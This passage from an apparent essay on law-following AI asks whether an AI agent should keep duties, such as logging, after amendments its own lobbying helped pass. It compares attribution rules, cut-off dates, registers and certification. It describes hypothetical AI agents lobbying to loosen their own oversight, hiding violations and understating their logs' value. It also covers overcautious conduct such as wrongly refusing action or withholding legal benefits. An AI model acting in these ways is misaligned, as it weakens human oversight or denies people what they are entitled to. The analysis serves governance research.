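The degree of responsibility does best on the first two rows. It covers both rival agents, while the but-for test covers neither, and it excludes the AI in version A, while the NESS test includes it. But these results depend on how many votes each AI moved, which a real AI rarely knows, so the choice of rule depends mostly on the row on available facts. The chance of having been decisive allows for uncertainty about that number but still requires an estimate of it.

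The NESS test requires only that the AI helped persuade one yes voter, so it is the only one of the four rules that a single instance could often apply by itself. But when it errs, it nearly always keeps a duty that would have ended anyway.

A possible compromise is to treat every yes voter the AI contacted as a moved vote and then apply the but-for test. This resembles the Swiss "could have" standard but adds a definite number. In the 54–47 vote, removing all ten contacts leaves 44 yes votes, so the AI keeps its logs. If it had contacted only three of those members, 51 yes votes would remain and it could stop keeping them. The vote result is public and the developer should have a list of contacts, so an outsider could check the calculation. Rival developers would have to combine their lists, because otherwise the test would again attribute the 56–45 vote to neither agent. Together the two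 agents contacted at least eight yes voters, and without those eight votes the amendment fails.

This method deliberately errs towards keeping the duty, but it can still miss members who followed a colleague the AI had persuaded. It also doesn't work when an AI drafts a clause or changes public opinion, because there are no contacts to count. For drafting, a record of who first proposed each clause could be used instead. For public opinion, no rule in the table gives a verdict that anyone could defend with real data, and checking whether the AI's answers were even-handed is more practical.

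### What each error costs

One error is to let an AI benefit from a law it engineered. Kolt and colleagues warn that legal alignment becomes less useful for controlling AI systems if those systems shape the law that governs them. Kolt compares AI agents with corporations, which gained legal recognition and then became powerful enough to shape the law, sometimes for anti-social ends. Kolt adds that very capable agents might avoid obvious violations while committing others that people cannot easily detect. Logs are one of the few ways to find such violations, so wrongly releasing an AI from a logging duty could make any later violations harder to discover.

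The opposite error is for an AI to disregard a change that the public validly made. O'Keefe and colleagues defend the legitimacy of American federal law partly on the grounds that bodies chosen by different electorates have to agree to it. An agent that ignores such a law denies the law's supporters part of what they won. It also makes its own conduct harder for other people to predict from the statute book.

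Extra caution can be dangerous. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the allies relying on it.

The relative losses from the two errors give a reason for choosing a particular threshold. Let p be the chance that the AI caused the amendment, D the loss from wrongly dropping the duty, and K the loss from wrongly keeping it. The expected loss is p × D from dropping the duty and (1 − p) × K from keeping it. Keeping it is therefore better whenever p is greater than K/(K + D).

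A threshold of one half is right if the two errors are equally bad, and a threshold of one fifth is right if wrongly dropping the duty is four times as bad as wrongly keeping it. In the 54–47 vote, if each of the ten contacts had a 0.2 chance of having been moved, the AI had a 12 per cent chance of having been decisive. Making it keep its logs is then worthwhile only if wrongly stopping would be more than about seven times as bad as wrongly continuing. That seems plausible for logs, which are usually cheap to store and impossible to recreate. But people should decide in advance how bad each error is, since an AI that decided this itself could gain by rating its logs as almost worthless.

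The formula also assumes that a correct attribution does no harm, which is sometimes false. Suppose a statute requires AI agents in hospitals to get a nurse's approval before changing a drug pump's settings. One agent discovers and reports a software fault that can cause an overdose within a minute. A few days later, the legislature votes 90 to 11 to let agents stop a faulty pump immediately and tell a nurse afterwards.

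Nobody else had noticed the fault, so all four rules correctly attribute the amendment to the agent. Under the discount rule, the agent must still wait for a nurse while the pump runs. The hospital could put another company's agent in charge of its pumps, but if the discount covers every copy of a widely used model, the hospital might not find a replacement in time.

### Four substitutes for estimating causes

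The simplest way to avoid causal questions is a fixed cut-off date. An AI would follow the law as it stood on, say, the day its developer released it, along with any stricter duties enacted later. It would keep its logs in both version A and version B, and nobody would have to count the votes that AI influence had changed. The AI could not loosen its own duties by lobbying after that date.

But a cut-off date also blocks changes that people made without any help from AI. If legislators lifted 3 per cent of agents' existing duties each year, about a quarter of the AI's original duties would no longer bind newer agents after ten years. The pump agent would have to wait for a nurse even if a human engineer had found the fault. A developer could also escape the old duties by releasing a new model with a cut-off date after the repeal, and the new model would then benefit from the old one's lobbying.

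A trigger based on recorded involvement would be narrower. An AI would keep an old duty only if a public register showed that an AI had lobbied for the amendment or drafted the clause that loosened the duty. The agent's four conversations would put the logging repeal on the register, whatever the margin of the vote. In the 56–45 vote, the register would cover both rival agents, and no one would have to decide which of them affected the result.

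If involvement included every summary that a legislator's staff requested from a chatbot, the register would soon list most bills. Registration would also disadvantage anyone who wanted agents to benefit from an amendment, which gives sponsors and companies a reason not to report AI involvement. A legislature could require sponsors to declare that no AI took part and treat a missing declaration as evidence that one did, but somebody would still have to check the declarations to catch false ones.

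The trigger gives the wrong result for the pump amendment, because the agent's warning to legislators is the sort of contact a register should include. An exemption for safety warnings would help, but somebody would have to distinguish warnings from lobbying. For example, an agent that wanted to end its logging duty could describe the danger of storing sensitive records and call that a safety warning.

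People could make the decision instead. Kolt and colleagues suggest that governments, or third parties they approve, could certify AI systems for use in high-risk fields. A similar body could certify amendments, and agents would keep following the old duty until the body confirmed that they could rely on the new law. Its members could consider whether the public, knowing what part an AI had played, would still have good reason to release agents from the duty. They would not need to calculate how many votes the AI had changed.

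In version A, the body might quickly release the agent from its logging duty, since 56 members supported the repeal without the AI's help. In version B, it might send the question back to the chamber. The body could release the pump agent on the day of the vote. None of the other substitutes can distinguish a life-saving amendment from a self-serving one in this way.

Certification also has drawbacks. The certifying body could develop a backlog, and AI agents or their owners could lobby it. It would also have something close to a veto over how statutes apply to agents. A legislature could keep that power by voting separately on whether agents may rely on an amendment despite AI involvement. The AI might lobby for that permission as well, so members would need to see a record of its involvement before voting.

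The remaining substitute is for the AI to obey both the old duty and the new law whenever they are compatible, whoever caused the change. This is easy for the logging repeal, since the AI can keep logs and still comply with the rest of the statute. The rule needs no register, cut-off date or certifying body. But if the AI did this after every amendment, a majority could add to its duties but never remove one, even if no AI had taken part in the debate.

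Harm is also possible when the two laws are compatible. The pump amendment permits agents to stop a pump but doesn't require it, so the agent can obey both laws by waiting for a nurse, and the patient may still receive an overdose.

Requiring an AI to obey both the old law and the amended one seems more useful as a temporary measure than as a permanent rule. An entry in the register could start this requirement, and a human panel could end it. The panel could also have the power to suspend the old duty immediately if keeping it endangered someone's life. An AI whose involvement nobody recorded would still be released from the old duty.

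### The democratic-authority objection

A more basic objection would apply even if an AI could measure its influence perfectly. The case for law-following AI depends on the legitimacy of enacted law, and an amendment that passes by 52 votes to 49 is enacted law. Legislators who are convinced by a lawful argument are doing their job, and the amendment is no less valid because an AI made the argument. If they later regret the change, they can vote again. Congress, for example, can alter an enacted measure only by enacting new legislation (Congressional Research Service, 2017).

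Courts often refuse to investigate how a statute was passed, even when someone alleges that the legislature broke the rules. Under the enrolled-bill rule, judges accept the final text signed by the presiding officers of both chambers as proof that the legislature passed it. For example, the advocacy group Public Citizen argued in court that the two chambers of Congress had not passed the same text (D.C. Circuit, 2007). The district court held that *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark*, an 1892 U.S. Supreme Court decision, ruled out the claim because the officers' signatures were "conclusive evidence" that Congress had passed the bill.

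Judges adopted this approach knowing that it could protect misconduct. *Carr v. Coke* (1895), decided by the Supreme Court of North Carolina, concerned a bill that officers had allegedly signed before each house had read it the required number of times. The court acknowledged that corrupt lobbyists would feel safer if courts could not look behind the record, but warned that allowing every such inquiry would release the evils of a "Pandora's box". It refused to investigate, even for fraud, and two justices dissented.

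In *Scott v. Clark County*, an 1879 Arkansas decision, the court was more concerned about people who rely on statutes. It reasoned that the public can't be expected to investigate how a signed act was passed in ordinary business, and that setting acts aside for slight causes would "destroy all confidence in legislation". A discount rule interferes with that reliance much less than setting an act aside, but people who deal with the AI would still need to know which statutes it was discounting.

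The enrolled-bill rule is not universal. In Oregon's version, set out in *Young v. Galloway* (1945), courts will not recognise an act if the legislature's journals affirmatively show that it did not pass. American judges also examine lawmakers' motives when someone alleges racial discrimination, as they did in *Hunter v. Underwood*.

A discount rule doesn't strictly conflict with the enrolled-bill rule, because the AI accepts that the legislature passed the amendment. But the comparison is uncomfortable for supporters of a discount rule. An AI with no legal authority to interpret statutes would be investigating why individual members voted as they did, when judges who have that authority often decline to check whether a bill received its required readings.

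The AI would also have to act on what it found, and if it decided for itself which amendments to honour, it would be exercising a power nobody had given it. Kolt and colleagues, discussing unjust laws, warn that AI systems designed to choose which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a related worry about AI systems that readily act on radically unorthodox legal conclusions.

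### When keeping an old duty breaks no law

An AI doesn't have to decide whether an amendment is valid. If a repeal lets agents stop keeping logs but does not order them to stop, an agent can keep them without settling that question. Similarly, a restaurant can still ban smoking on its terrace after the city lifts its ban, without defying the city council or preventing its neighbours from allowing smoking. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, which leaves room for stricter standards.

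The reply is more convincing if people adopt the discount rule and an outside body applies it. A developer can generally make its product more cautious than the law requires, and a legislature could make the rule compulsory. Kolt quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that every AI model's constitution could in principle be required to begin with a "special section that takes precedence". If a legislature put a discount rule in that section, the AI would be following enacted law when it discounted the amendment.

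An agent that keeps following an old duty can still break the law, as it would if it kept its logs after an amendment ordered agents to delete them. Less obviously, an agent may harm someone by failing to use a new permission. After the pump amendment, a court might find it negligent to let a faulty pump run while waiting for a nurse. The workshop proceedings describe a proposal to judge an AI unreasonable if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for humans and AIs doing the same work. An agent that waited while others stopped the pumps could easily fail that test.

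The reply also fails when the old restriction burdens other people. Suppose an AI agent decides benefit claims for a government agency. The old statute required it to reject anyone with less than five years' residence, and an amendment that the AI helped draft cuts the requirement to one year. If the agent keeps applying the stricter rule, it denies people money they are now legally entitled to. O'Keefe and colleagues consider law-following most important for agents that exercise government power, but the reply is often weakest for those agents.

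Finally, a choice that is harmless when one agent makes it can cause problems when many do. Suppose most agents in an industry run on one model, and the discount rule applies to every copy. After the 52–49 repeal, they all keep logging, and their owners keep paying for a system that the legislature made optional. No agent breaks the law, but the legislature would need the developer's cooperation for the repeal to have much practical effect.
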